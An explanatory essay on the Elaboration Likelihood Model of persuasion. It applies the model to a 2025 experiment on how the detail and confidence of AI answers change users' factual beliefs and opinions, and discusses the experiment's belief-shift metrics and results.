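# Detail, confidence and belief change: AI answers and the Elaboration Likelihood Model

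## The two routes to persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model

The Elaboration Likelihood Model is a theory in social psychology about how messages change people's attitudes. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo began work on it in the late 1970s and set it out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They argued that messages persuade people in two main ways. Sometimes people think about the arguments and find them good, and sometimes they rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's reputation, without examining the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo predicted that people who had weighed the arguments would keep their new opinions longer and act on them more often. Researchers have since applied the model to advertising, health campaigns and politics, and it offers a way to think about what happens when someone reads an AI system's answer.

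One such reader, a hypothetical one, has to judge whether the 2016 Summer Olympics took place in Rio de Janeiro. She half remembers London, so she puts the chance at 35%. Then she reads an AI's answer, "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil", which cites the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, and she raises her rating to 80%. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) gives this answer as an example from its experiment on AI answers and belief change.

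That answer could have influenced her in several ways. The word "Rio" might have reminded her of the opening ceremony, so that she checked the answer against her own memory. The encyclopaedia's name alone might have been enough. She might simply trust AI systems on such questions. The hesitant wording may have held her back a little, or it may have made the answer seem honest. Her rating is 80% in every case, but on Petty and Cacioppo's account it is more secure in some than in others. A friend who insists on London should find it easier to talk her out of Rio if she relied only on the encyclopaedia's name.

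### The problem of conflicting findings

Petty and Cacioppo started from the conflicting results of earlier persuasion research. By the 1970s psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion but agreed on very little. Muzafer Sherif, a psychologist who reviewed the field in 1977, complained of a "scanty yield" from a tremendous output. Petty and Cacioppo wrote that nearly every variable studied increased persuasion in some situations, decreased it in others and made no difference in still others. Even the effect of a speaker's expertise varied. It increased persuasion in a 1953 experiment and had no effect in one from 1970, while a 1978 experiment found that it could reduce persuasion.

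Petty and Cacioppo were reading studies of how long attitude change lasts when they came to suspect that the literature had mixed two processes together. An expert's name, for example, might sway people who are hardly thinking about the message but have little effect on people who are thinking hard. Experiments with contradictory results could then all be right, because the experimenters had put their audiences in different states of mind. The theory is mostly an attempt to predict which state an audience will be in and what follows from it.

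### Elaboration, motivation and ability

The model is named after "elaboration", which means thinking about the information that bears on an issue, including relating it to what one already knows. Elaboration ranges from giving the information no thought at all to examining every argument, searching one's memory for anything relevant, drawing one's own inferences and working the result into one's overall view. The Olympics reader would be near the high end if she recalled that London hosted the Games in 2012 and that they come every four years, and concluded that London in 2016 could not be right.

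The two routes describe persuasion near the ends of this continuum. On the central route, people are persuaded mainly by weighing the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, they are persuaded mainly by a cue, a feature such as an expert source that can persuade them even if they don't weigh the arguments. Most real cases presumably lie between the two, and the model is less informative about the middle of the range than about its ends.

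How much a person elaborates depends on her motivation and ability. Her motivation depends on whether the issue affects her, whether she is responsible for the judgement, and whether she enjoys thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Her ability depends on her knowledge of the topic, the clarity of the message and the distractions around her. The central route requires both motivation and ability. Someone who knows no pharmacology may badly want to know whether two medicines interact and still have to rely on how credible the source seems.

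### The seven postulates

Petty and Cacioppo condensed the model into seven postulates. The first is that people want to hold attitudes that are correct by their own standards, since an opinion on something like tax reform can't be checked against a known answer. The second is that how much thinking people are willing and able to do to reach such attitudes varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next. When the Secretary of the Treasury proposes a tax reform, one citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and reworks his own return under the new rules. Another backs the plan because he trusts the Secretary. A third rejects it because he rejects all tax increases. People have to take some shortcuts like these, because nobody could examine every message they receive in a day and still get anything else done.

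The third postulate does most to explain the conflicting findings. It holds that any variable in the message, source or situation can affect persuasion as an argument, as a cue, or by changing how much people think and in what direction. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an advertisement for an invented cigarette brand, in which a man and a woman ride horses through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy. An older smoker who worries about tar may read the reasons and weigh them as arguments, while a teenager who doesn't smoke may notice only that there are many, so the number becomes a cue. Similarly, the rugged scenery is relevant information about the product to a teenager who smokes to look tough, but just a pleasant picture to a non-smoker over fifty.

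Nobody can therefore sort the parts of a message into arguments and cues by inspecting the message alone. The reference to the *Britannica* in the Olympics answer could play any of the three roles. A reader might reason that an encyclopaedia published in the year of the Games is unlikely to get the host city wrong, and treat the reference as evidence. She might notice only that the answer has a source. Or the reference might persuade her to read the answer carefully, in which case its effect depends on what she then thinks of the rest.

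The fourth postulate covers variables that raise or lower scrutiny fairly evenly. More scrutiny makes good arguments look better and bad ones look worse, while less scrutiny makes the difference less apparent. Distraction is the best-known case. According to Simply Psychology's online overview, *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, distraction usually weakens a strong message by interrupting the favourable thoughts it would have produced, but can help a weak message by interrupting objections. The fifth postulate covers variables that bias thinking towards one side. A couple comparing mortgages can follow the evidence because they want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents have a strong stake in the answer. If they think hard but one-sidedly about the evidence, they are still elaborating, so central-route thinking is not necessarily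 good reasoning.

The sixth postulate is that cues matter more, relative to arguments, as people become less motivated or less able to examine the arguments. Cues can still have some influence when people examine the arguments closely. A person who accepts an answer because of a cue, and later finds that the question matters to her, can go back to the arguments she remembers and change her mind by the central route. But memory is selective, and Petty and Cacioppo warned that this second look may well be biased.

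According to the seventh postulate, changes that come mostly from weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist attack better than changes that come mostly from cues. The proposed explanation is that a person who evaluates several arguments repeatedly draws on her existing knowledge of the issue, and each use strengthens the links between its parts. A person who relies on a cue may draw on that knowledge only once, or not at all if she judges only the source. The first person can therefore recall her opinion and the reasons for it more easily later. Petty and Cacioppo also suggested that people who sense that they have thought a matter through may feel more confident in their conclusion, and that this confidence may itself make them slower to abandon it.

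This prediction compares people who received the same message and changed by the same amount, some by one route and some by the other, so a small change by the central route need not outlast a large one by the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo also allowed that cues can produce lasting attitudes if people meet them often enough, which is how they understood repetitive advertising. Testing whether AI answers show any such difference in durability would require experiments that follow people over time.

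### The experiment of 1981

The best-known test of the trade-off came before the full statement of the theory. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) recruited 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri and told them that the university's new chancellor was collecting proposals for policy changes. The students thought they were rating recordings of these proposals for broadcast quality. Each heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating, an idea students had little reason to welcome.

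The experimenters varied three things independently. They manipulated involvement, which is how much an issue matters to a person, by telling half the students that the changes would come the following year and the other half that they would come in ten years, long after the students had left. They varied the expertise of the source by attributing the report either to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, headed by a Princeton professor, or to a class at a local high school. They also varied the quality of the arguments. The strong version cited statistics and other data, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

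Both versions were the same length and contained eight arguments. Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern by giving people few or many arguments, but listeners can count arguments without thinking about them, so the number alone may have persuaded them. Petty and colleagues therefore kept the number constant. They chose the arguments by pretest, classing those that provoked mostly favourable thoughts as strong and those that provoked mostly objections as weak. This guarantees that the arguments differ in their effect on people who think about them, but it doesn't explain what makes an argument strong.

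The students then rated the exam proposal on scales such as good to bad and beneficial to harmful, and reported how far they agreed with it. Petty and colleagues combined the answers into one standardised score, on which higher numbers mean more favourable attitudes:

| Involvement and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High involvement, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
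| High involvement, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low involvement, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Low involvement, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who expected to face the exam, strong arguments produced about 1.1 points more agreement than weak ones on average, while the Carnegie Commission produced only about 0.1 points more than the high-school class. Among students who would never face it, the difference between strong and weak arguments was only about 0.3, and the difference between the sources was 0.7. Both changes between the two groups were statistically significant, fairly clearly for argument quality (F = 6.05, p < .02), but the one for expertise only just passed the usual threshold (F = 3.92, p < .05).

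The evidence about cues is weaker in other ways too. Among the uninvolved students, the expert source did reliably better than the high-school class only when the arguments were weak. A further 18 students heard no message and scored −0.18. Only the two groups of involved students who heard strong arguments, one group for each source, ended up reliably more favourable than that. So the experiment shows that the uninvolved students' attitudes differed with the source's expertise, but it gives much weaker evidence that the expert source made any of them more favourable to the exam than hearing no message would have.

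The students also rated how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The expert label raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Although the experiment was designed to keep source and argument separate, the arguments affected the students' judgment of the speaker's expertise more than the report's supposed origin did.

Personal importance does not always lead people to take the central route. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) pooled the available experiments and concluded that researchers had used "involvement" to mean three different things. The Missouri pattern held when an issue affected people's practical goals, as a graduation exam does. Involved people were then more persuaded by strong arguments and, less consistently, less persuaded by weak ones. When an issue touched their enduring values,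 involved people were simply harder to persuade. When people were concerned with the impression they would make on others, involvement lowered persuasion slightly.

A related experiment from 1983 used need for cognition in place of involvement, and found that argument quality mattered more to people who enjoy thinking. Attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, tested the finding with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference between people high and low in need for cognition was not reliable. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then tried a revised procedure on 1,219 people at nine sites and found the predicted pattern,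 but the effect was much smaller than in the study that had proposed the revision. Simply Psychology cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, that broadly supported the model's central prediction. The pattern seems to be real, but a single experiment of modest size probably can't be relied on to show it.

Some critics doubt that there are two routes at all. Kruglanski and Thompson argued in 1999 that experimenters had made their cues short and simple and their arguments long and hard. The 1981 experiment is open to this objection because it described the source in a phrase, while the arguments filled a recording. Kruglanski and Thompson held that people always reason in the same way, from evidence to conclusion, and that those who lack motivation or ability rely only on the easy evidence. They maintained that a complicated cue, such as an expert's CV of several pages,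 sways only people who are thinking hard, just as a complicated argument does.

This dispute may matter less than it seems for predicting who will respond to what, because both sides expect difficult material to have more influence on people who make an effort. A more awkward problem is that researchers often reason in a circle. When argument quality makes a difference, they infer that people elaborated, and then use elaboration to explain the difference. Because the third postulate also lets any variable play any of three roles, the model could then fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers can avoid this by measuring or manipulating elaboration separately, as Petty and colleagues did with involvement.

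### Why effort alone does not make a route central

The Missouri students also had four minutes to write down every argument they could remember. Those who would face the exam recalled no more than those who would not, and students who remembered more did not agree more with either version of the message. The involved students apparently differed from the others in what they thought of the arguments. People can understand and remember a message without elaborating on it.

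People can also work hard without elaborating. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a listener who notices that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, infers that he must be sincere, and accepts what he advocates. This inference takes some thought, but it concerns the speaker rather than the merits of the proposal, so the listener has taken the peripheral route.

Their longer example is of two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and relates each question to what she knows about the subject. The other hasn't, and relies on theories about exams, such as that the first option is seldom right, or that after two "c" answers the next is probably "b". He may reason at length and use a good deal of prior knowledge, but that knowledge is about exams and doesn't help him assess what the question is asking. His answers will also change more than hers if they retake the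 test.

The same is true of the Olympics reader. Suppose she spends five minutes wondering how often AI systems get sports facts right, whether they make up references, and whether this one's answer sounds confident. If she then accepts Rio because such systems are usually reliable, she has followed the peripheral route as Petty and Cacioppo define it, however long she spent thinking. Reading time and reported effort are therefore imperfect measures of which route a reader has taken. Effort and elaboration usually rise together, but a text full of distracting labels takes more effort to read and may leave the reader less able to judge its arguments.

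This verdict is somewhat odd, though, because if the reader has no memory of the 2016 Games, the reliability of the source is nearly all the evidence she can get, and it is sensible to think about it carefully. Petty and Cacioppo's definition of an argument partly allows for this, since it includes any information in a message that helps a person judge what she regards as the true merits of a position. An encyclopaedia's name has a lot of bearing on where the Olympics took place, whereas the Carnegie Commission's name has little bearing on whether an exam would be good for Missouri students. Arguments and cues are therefore harder to tell apart for questions of fact than for the questions on which Petty and Cacioppo built their model.

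### Attitudes and beliefs

Those questions were about attitudes. Petty and Cacioppo define an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue as good or bad, wise or foolish. A belief, here, is something a person accepts as true. Beliefs supply many of the reasons for attitudes. A student who comes to believe that exams raise test scores has a reason to favour exams, though she may still strongly dislike the idea.

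Many studies of persuasion by AI measure beliefs. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of that research, describes belief change as a shift in what people accept as true or in how strongly they agree with particular factual or speculative statements. In one experiment it covers, by Goldstein and colleagues, 43.5% of people who read a propaganda article generated by the language model GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of people who had read nothing. In another, by Karakaş and Jaeger, a conversation with a language model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, though a person could give up both beliefs and still like meat just as much.

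The model's logic probably applies to beliefs too, at least in part. In *Elaboration and numerical anchoring*, Wegener, Blankenship and colleagues (2010) extended it to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. They proposed that the same estimate, like the same attitude, can come from a lot of thinking or very little. Estimates of quantity are closer to factual beliefs than opinions about an exam are.

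Unlike attitudes, such as an opinion about graduation exams, answers to questions of fact can be wrong. A reader who moves from 35% to 80% on Rio has become more accurate, whichever route she took, and part of what looks like persuasion is ordinary learning. Wu and colleagues asked their participants both how likely a factual claim was to be true and how far they agreed with a subjective statement. Agreement with a subjective statement is closer to an attitude, though it is still not quite the same as an evaluation of a thing. Wu and colleagues do not cite Petty and Cacioppo, and they did not design their experiment to tell the two routes apart, so explaining their results in terms of routes is an interpretation that needs its own evidence.

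## How a change of stance differs from a change of conviction

The Olympics reader who moves from 35% to 80% on Rio changes sides and also ends up more convinced, while a reader who moves from 65% to 80% only becomes more convinced. Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish these cases. They argued that most earlier studies had recorded only whether people accepted an AI's suggestion or changed their minds, which misses anyone who keeps the same view but becomes more or less sure of it.

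### Belief switch and belief shift

Participants rated each factual claim or opinion on a slider from 0% to 100% before reading the AI's answer and again afterward, when they could see their first rating on the scale. Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from every rating, giving scores from −50 to +50. Nobody could score zero, because the slider would not stop at 50%. The sign of the score is the person's stance, or the side they take, and its distance from zero is their belief strength. For example, a rating of 35% becomes −15, a fairly weak belief that the claim is false.

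Let xᵢ be the belief before the answer, xₚ the belief after it, and a the AI's stance, which is +1 if the answer supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A belief switch occurs when the two ratings lie on opposite sides of zero:

xₚ · xᵢ < 0

Belief shift is the number of points a person moves towards the AI's stance:

shift = a · (xₚ − xᵢ)

The shift can range from −100 to +100. The factor a makes it positive when the reader moves towards the AI's position, whichever side the AI takes. The Olympics reader goes from −15 to +30 after an answer that supports the claim, so she switches sides and her shift is 45.

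The formula for a switch leaves out the AI's stance, so it counts people who went from agreeing with the AI to disagreeing as well as people who did the reverse. Wu and colleagues separate these cases by sorting responses into five outcomes. In a flip, the reader crosses to the AI's side. In reinforcement, she starts on the AI's side and moves further in that direction. In weakening, she moves towards the AI's stance but stays on the opposite side. An unchanged response has the same rating before and after. A deviation is any movement away from the AI's stance, whether or not the reader crosses the midpoint.

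Suppose the AI supports a claim, so that a = +1. The first three readers below all move 20 points towards it:

| Outcome | Before | After | Switch | Shift | Change in belief strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | −10 | +10 | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Weakening | −40 | −20 | No | 20 | −20 |
| Reinforcement | +10 | +30 | No | 20 | +20 |
| Unchanged | +30 | +30 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation | +10 | −10 | Yes | −20 | 0 |
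| Deviation | −10 | −30 | No | −20 | +20 |

### What a shift of 20 points can mean

Wu and colleagues describe belief shift as the extent to which people adjust their conviction towards or away from the AI's stance. That fits reinforcement, where the shift equals the gain in belief strength, and weakening, where it equals the loss. In a flip, though, the shift is the old strength plus the new one. A reader who goes from −20 to +20 has a shift of 40, but she is as convinced as before, only of the opposite view. A 40-point flip could also leave a firm opponent with almost no view (−39 to +1) or give someone with almost no view a firm one (−1 to +39). An average shift therefore can't show by itself whether people became more convinced.

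The scale also limits how far people can move. The largest possible shift is 50 − a · xᵢ. When the AI supports the claim, a reader who starts at +45 can move only 5 points towards it, while a reader who starts at −45 can move 95. If the first reader moves to +50 and the second to −40, both shift by 5, but only the first has reached the end of the scale.

This ceiling probably does little to distort comparisons between kinds of answer. Wu and colleagues showed every participant every kind, with randomly chosen claims, so initial beliefs should be similar for each. The ceiling may still hide differences among readers who agreed strongly from the start. Comparisons between people with strong and weak initial beliefs are harder to interpret, because a stronger belief leaves less room to move for a reader who agrees with the AI and more room for one who disagrees. Wu and colleagues' statistical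 models adjust for initial strength and perceived agreement with the AI as separate terms, so they can't capture an effect that reverses between readers who agree and readers who disagree.

For factual claims the ratings are probabilities, so one can also calculate how much weight each reader gave the answer. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the odds after seeing evidence are the odds before it multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. The reader who flips in the table goes from 40% to 60%, so her odds rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. The reader whose belief is reinforced goes from 60% to 80%, a factor of about 2.7, and the reader whose belief weakens goes from 10% to 30%, a factor of about 3.9. If the readers mean their ratings literally, the third gave the answer the most weight, despite still thinking the claim is false.

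### Whether crossing the midpoint matters

A switch can be a small change. Someone with no opinion still has to put the slider at 49% or 51%, so a move of two points counts as a switch. There is still some reason to single out switches, because people often have to act on one side or the other. *The Attitude–Behavior Relationship Revisited* (Bechler, Tormala and Rucker, 2021) compared attitudes with behaviour using 4,101 online participants and 321,876 online reviews. Behaviour differed little between extremely and moderately negative attitudes, changed most steeply where attitudes crossed from negative to positive, and levelled off towards the extremely positive end. If AI answers work in the same way, a reader who goes from −10 to +10 should change her behaviour more than one who goes from +10 to +30.

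In experiments with 2,880 participants in total, *Perceiving Attitude Change* (2019) found that people judged a move from negative to positive to be greater than an equally large move within one side. A change of side may therefore seem dramatic partly because of how observers perceive it.

Both sets of studies concern attitudes, and the midpoint may matter less for beliefs about facts. A patient might refuse to combine two medicines if she thinks there is at least a 15% chance that they interact. An answer that raises her estimate from 5% to 15% would then change what she does, even though her estimate is still well below the midpoint.

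### Three meanings of "strength"

Wu and colleagues use "belief strength" to mean only a belief's distance from neutrality on a scale. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a handbook review of attitude research, call this distance "extremity" and distinguish it from attitude certainty and attitude strength. Attitude certainty is how confident a person feels in her attitude. Attitude strength is how well the attitude resists persuasion, how long it lasts and how much it influences thought and behaviour. Extremity and certainty both help to predict attitude strength, but a person can hold an extreme attitude, or feel certain of one, without that attitude being strong.

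Certainty is a judgement about another judgement. Suppose a weather forecaster and a passer-by both put the chance of rain at 70%, so both have a belief strength of 20. The forecaster has studied the charts and is sure that 70% is about right, whereas the passer-by has glanced at the sky and would drop the figure as soon as anyone questioned it. Similarly, a person may agree only mildly with a policy and be quite sure that mild agreement is the right response. Wu and colleagues wrote that their slider recorded participants' "level of certainty", but they did not separately ask how sure people were of their ratings.

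Certainty has at least two parts. In *Unpacking attitude certainty*, Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) distinguished clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, from correctness, the sense that it is the right one to have. In one of their experiments, students gave their opinion of a new university policy. Regardless of the students' answers, the researchers then told some that most other students agreed with them and others that very few did. Those who thought most students agreed felt more certain, particularly that their opinion was correct.

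Certainty can change even when the attitude doesn't. Tormala and Petty (2002) asked people to argue against a message that opposed their views. They told some people that the message's arguments were strong and others that they were weak, although everyone received the same ones. Neither group moved towards the message, but only those who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original attitudes. They seem to have reasoned that if their view could withstand strong arguments, it was probably right.

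Resistance can also make people less sure. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (Rucker and colleagues, 2014) describes two shoppers who both turn down a salesperson. One thinks of good replies at once and concludes that he must be right. The other can't think of any, nearly gives in, and begins to doubt himself. Their attitudes to the product look the same, but Rucker and colleagues expect the second shopper to be easier to persuade next time. Two readers who argued with an AI's answer in these ways but kept their ratings would both count as unchanged in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where 22.1% of responses were unchanged.

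An answer could also make people more certain when they accept it. Rucker and Petty (2004) found that people persuaded by an advertisement were more certain of their new attitudes if they had tried to consider its negative aspects than if they had considered only the positive ones. Tormala and Rucker also report that people feel more certain when they have more information about something, or when the information comes from an expert. A detailed AI answer might therefore make a reader at +30 more certain of her view but leave her at +30, and the slider would not measure that change.

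Attitudes that are extreme or held with certainty are usually also strong, meaning that they last and resist persuasion, but not always. Bassili (1996) asked people about employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then raised counterpoints, and found that those with more extreme attitudes adjusted them less. He also found that people who were more certain of their attitudes to a political candidate were more likely to report similar attitudes at least ten days later. But McGuire showed in the 1960s that people could be extremely sure of a truism, such as that people should brush their teeth daily, and still be easy to talk out of it, because they had never had to defend it. In an experiment by Litt and Tormala (2010), people who had made a difficult choice came to like the chosen option very much, but even slight negative feedback could often change their minds.

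Greater certainty doesn't always make an attitude more durable either. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker proposed in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. On that view, a person who becomes surer that she has mixed feelings about a policy may become easier to persuade, because mixed feelings tend to leave people open to persuasion. The slider is a poor guide here too, because a rating near the midpoint could come from someone with mixed feelings or from someone who doesn't care.

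### What the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts

The model mainly addresses the amount, direction and durability of change. None of its postulates assigns reversals to one route, central or peripheral, and shifts to the other. The word "shift" can cause confusion, because Petty and Cacioppo's diagram in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* labels the result of the peripheral route a "peripheral attitude shift" and the result of the central route a positive or negative "attitude change". Their "shift" is change that comes from a cue, whereas the shift that Wu and colleagues measure is a number of points and can result from either route.

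Whether a reader reverses her stance depends on where she starts and how far she moves. If she starts at −10, she needs to move 11 points, and either a good argument or a trusted source could move her that far. If she starts at −40, she needs to move 41, and under the model she could fall short by either route. She may think hard about the answer but let her existing view guide her thoughts, so that she mostly finds objections. Or she may dismiss the answer because it is so far from what she believes. Petty and Cacioppo count this dismissal as peripheral because she has judged the answer's position without weighing its arguments. So neither a reversal nor a failure to reverse is good evidence of which route she took.

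The model bases its prediction of how long a new view will last on the route the reader took to it, not on whether the reader crossed the midpoint. If one reader moves from −10 to +10 and another moves from +10 to +30 by the same route, the model does not predict which new view will last longer.

Some evidence suggests, however, that an old opinion still has an effect after it is reversed. Petty and colleagues (2006) gave participants favourable information about one man and unfavourable information about another, then told half of them that the two sets had been swapped. These participants reversed their opinions and reported no inner conflict. Yet they examined new information about the men more carefully than people who had held the same opinions all along, as if some doubt remained. A reader who moves from −20 to +20 may therefore differ from one who was at +20 from the start.

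Later work supports Petty and Cacioppo's suggestion that people feel more confident when they sense that they have thought a matter through, but also shows that the impression of having thought is enough. Barden and Petty (2008) asked people to list their thoughts about an issue, then told them they had listed either more or fewer than most others. Those told they had listed more believed they had thought harder, and they felt more certain of their attitudes. Similarly, a reader who has worked through a long AI answer might feel sure of her conclusion even if she weighed little of the answer's content.

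## The experiment that varied the detail and confidence of AI answers

Wu and colleagues varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were, and measured people's beliefs before and after they read them. They predicted that detailed answers would change beliefs more than brief ones, that confident answers would change them more than hesitant ones, and that answers about facts would have more influence than comments on opinions. The results supported the predictions about detail and facts. The prediction about confidence was only partly right, because the most confident answers changed beliefs less on average than answers in a plain tone.

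### Participants and procedure

The researchers recruited 320 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the responses of 304. Their median age was 37. About 85% had at least a bachelor's degree, far more than among American adults generally, and 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI. After a pilot with 57 people, the researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before they collected the main data.

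The researchers excluded six people who failed an attention check and ten who scored below 50% on the factual claims. The AI's factual answers were always correct, so if they scored accuracy after people had read those answers, they removed the ten who followed the AI least. This could slightly inflate the average movement towards the AI, but it shouldn't favour one kind of answer over another because every participant saw every kind.

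Each participant completed 24 scored trials in random order, 12 with factual claims and 12 with opinions. Participants imagined they were fact-checkers for a public database when judging the factual claims, and members of an online discussion board when judging the opinions. The researchers took 120 factual claims from FAVIQ, a dataset based on real search questions, and avoided claims that were common knowledge. They took 120 opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views for others to challenge.

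In each trial, a participant rated the claim, read an AI answer written in advance, and said which side she thought the AI had taken. She then rated the claim again and reported how much the AI had influenced her, on a scale from 0 to 100. She couldn't ask the AI anything, and the researchers told her not to look anything up.

The AI supported participants' initial opinions in half of the opinion trials and opposed them in the other half. In the factual trials, its answer matched the participant's initial view 63.3% of the time. Participants weren't told that the factual answers were always correct, and they received no feedback. They earned $5.60, plus a $1.60 bonus that depended on their accuracy on the factual claims. The bonus gave them a small financial reason to follow good evidence on those claims, but they had no financial reason to revise their opinions.

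The experiment had no condition in which people rated a claim twice without reading an answer. Some of the change in ratings may therefore come from people reconsidering the claim on their own or using the slider carelessly. This affects estimates of the total change more than comparisons between kinds of answer.

### How the answers were worded

The researchers defined detail by the number of citations, key facts and statistics in an answer. A low-detail answer had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail answer had at least two of each. They defined confidence by wording. Low-confidence answers contained hedges, such as "might", "possibly" or "I'm not sure". High-confidence answers contained emphatic expressions, such as "undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say". Medium-confidence answers contained neither.

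The table applies these rules to the Olympics question. Only the brief, low-confidence answer comes from the experiment, and the other five are invented illustrations:

| Confidence | Low detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|
| Low | I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Source: Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016). | I'm not sure, but it was possibly Rio de Janeiro (Encyclopedia Britannica). Rio might have beaten Madrid by 66 votes to 32, and perhaps 11,000 athletes competed (International Olympic Committee). |
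| Medium | It was Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Encyclopedia Britannica). | It was Rio de Janeiro (Encyclopedia Britannica). Rio beat Madrid by 66 votes to 32, and about 11,000 athletes competed (International Olympic Committee). |
| High | It was undoubtedly Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Encyclopedia Britannica). | I can confidently say that it was Rio de Janeiro (Encyclopedia Britannica). Rio clearly beat Madrid, by 66 votes to 32, and about 11,000 athletes competed (International Olympic Committee). |

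The label "medium confidence" is slightly misleading, because it refers to plain assertions such as "It was Rio de Janeiro". People usually state facts they know this way, and the language model also wrote this way by default. So even if medium-confidence answers are the most persuasive, an AI wouldn't necessarily persuade people best by sounding moderately unsure. Wu and colleagues also sometimes call the high-confidence answers "overconfident", which doesn't fit the factual trials, where those answers were correct.

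A language model first wrote a brief, plain version of each answer. The researchers gave this back to the model with further facts and had it write a detailed version. They then had it add hedges or emphatic phrases to each version while keeping the content the same. This produced six answers for each factual claim and twelve for each opinion, six in favour and six against, or 2,160 in all. On average, about five participants read each factual answer and two or three read each answer about an opinion, so a few unusually persuasive answers are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers report no check that readers perceived the three tones as intended.

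The confidence labels in their illustration of the two tasks also seem to be swapped. The caption describes the Olympics answer as highly confident, although the answer contains "might", and describes a comment on an opinion as unconfident, although the main text describes it as strongly confident.

### How far beliefs moved

After participants read the answers, their agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0% for factual claims and from 50.0% to 65.2% for opinions. For the factual claims, agreeing with the AI meant being correct, so accuracy also rose by 16.7 percentage points.

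Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of all trials. The AI opposed their initial view in only about 43% of trials, so they switched in nearly half of the trials where they could. In another 28.7% of trials, they already agreed with the AI and became more convinced, and in 9.0% they kept an opposing view but held it less strongly.

The averages for each kind of answer were as follows:

| Kind of answer | Mean shift towards the AI (points) | Mean reported influence (0–100) |
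|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Medium confidence | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| High confidence | 13.2 | 61.9 |
| Low detail | 11.6 | 59.1 |
| High detail | about 14.7 (printed as 11.6) | 62.0 |

The figure of 14.7 is a reconstruction. Wu and colleagues give 11.6 as the mean shift for both levels of detail, yet report that detail significantly increased the shift. Each participant saw equal numbers of brief and detailed answers, so the two means should average to the overall mean. The means for the three confidence levels and the means for the two tasks both imply an overall mean of about 13.1. If one level of detail had a mean of 11.6, the other must have had a mean of about 14.7. The detailed answers presumably had the higher mean, since the researchers estimated with a statistical model that detail added 3.72 points (standard error 1.16, p = .001).

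In the same model, medium confidence added an estimated 5.84 points compared with low confidence, and high confidence added 3.42, both statistically significant differences. The researchers analyzed switches with a logistic model, which estimates effects on the odds of changing sides. Detail had a coefficient of 0.87, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and medium confidence had a coefficient of 0.76, which multiplies them by about 2.1. Both coefficients had a standard error of 0.18. For example, a reader with a 40% chance of switching after a brief, low-confidence answer would have about a 59% chance after a brief, medium-confidence one. High confidence had no detectable effect on switches compared with low confidence, and the paper doesn't give its coefficient.

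In most trials, participants moved between about 0 and 25 points towards the AI, but in a smaller cluster of trials, people changed sides and moved around 50 points. The 5-point difference in mean shift between low and medium confidence could therefore arise if ten more people in every hundred changed sides, moving about 50 points each, and nobody else responded differently. The published averages don't show how much of the difference came from people changing sides and how much from people who kept their stance.

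### Task, initial belief and misread answers

Factual answers moved people 15.4 points on average, compared with 10.9 for comments on opinions. Participants also switched sides more readily on factual claims and reported more influence from the AI (66.6 against 54.5). In the model, the difference in shift between the tasks grows from 4.5 to 6.57 points, probably because the model adjusts for disagreement. People moved much further when they thought the AI disagreed with them, and it disagreed more often in the opinion trials.

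The difference between the tasks is harder to explain. Facts can be checked, but the factual trials also had a cash bonus, answers that were always correct, and claims chosen to be unfamiliar. The comments on opinions argued for whichever side the experiment required. Any of these differences might have contributed.

People with stronger initial beliefs switched less often (coefficient −0.89) and shifted less (−3.11 points). The paper doesn't state the unit of belief strength for these coefficients. It is probably one standard deviation. It can't be a single point on the 50-point strength scale, because the predicted effects would then be far too large.

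The researchers also classed initial beliefs as weak if they were within 25 points of the midpoint and strong if they were further away. Detail and tone seemed to make more difference when initial beliefs were weak. The researchers did not include this pattern in their statistical model, so it is more tentative than the main results.

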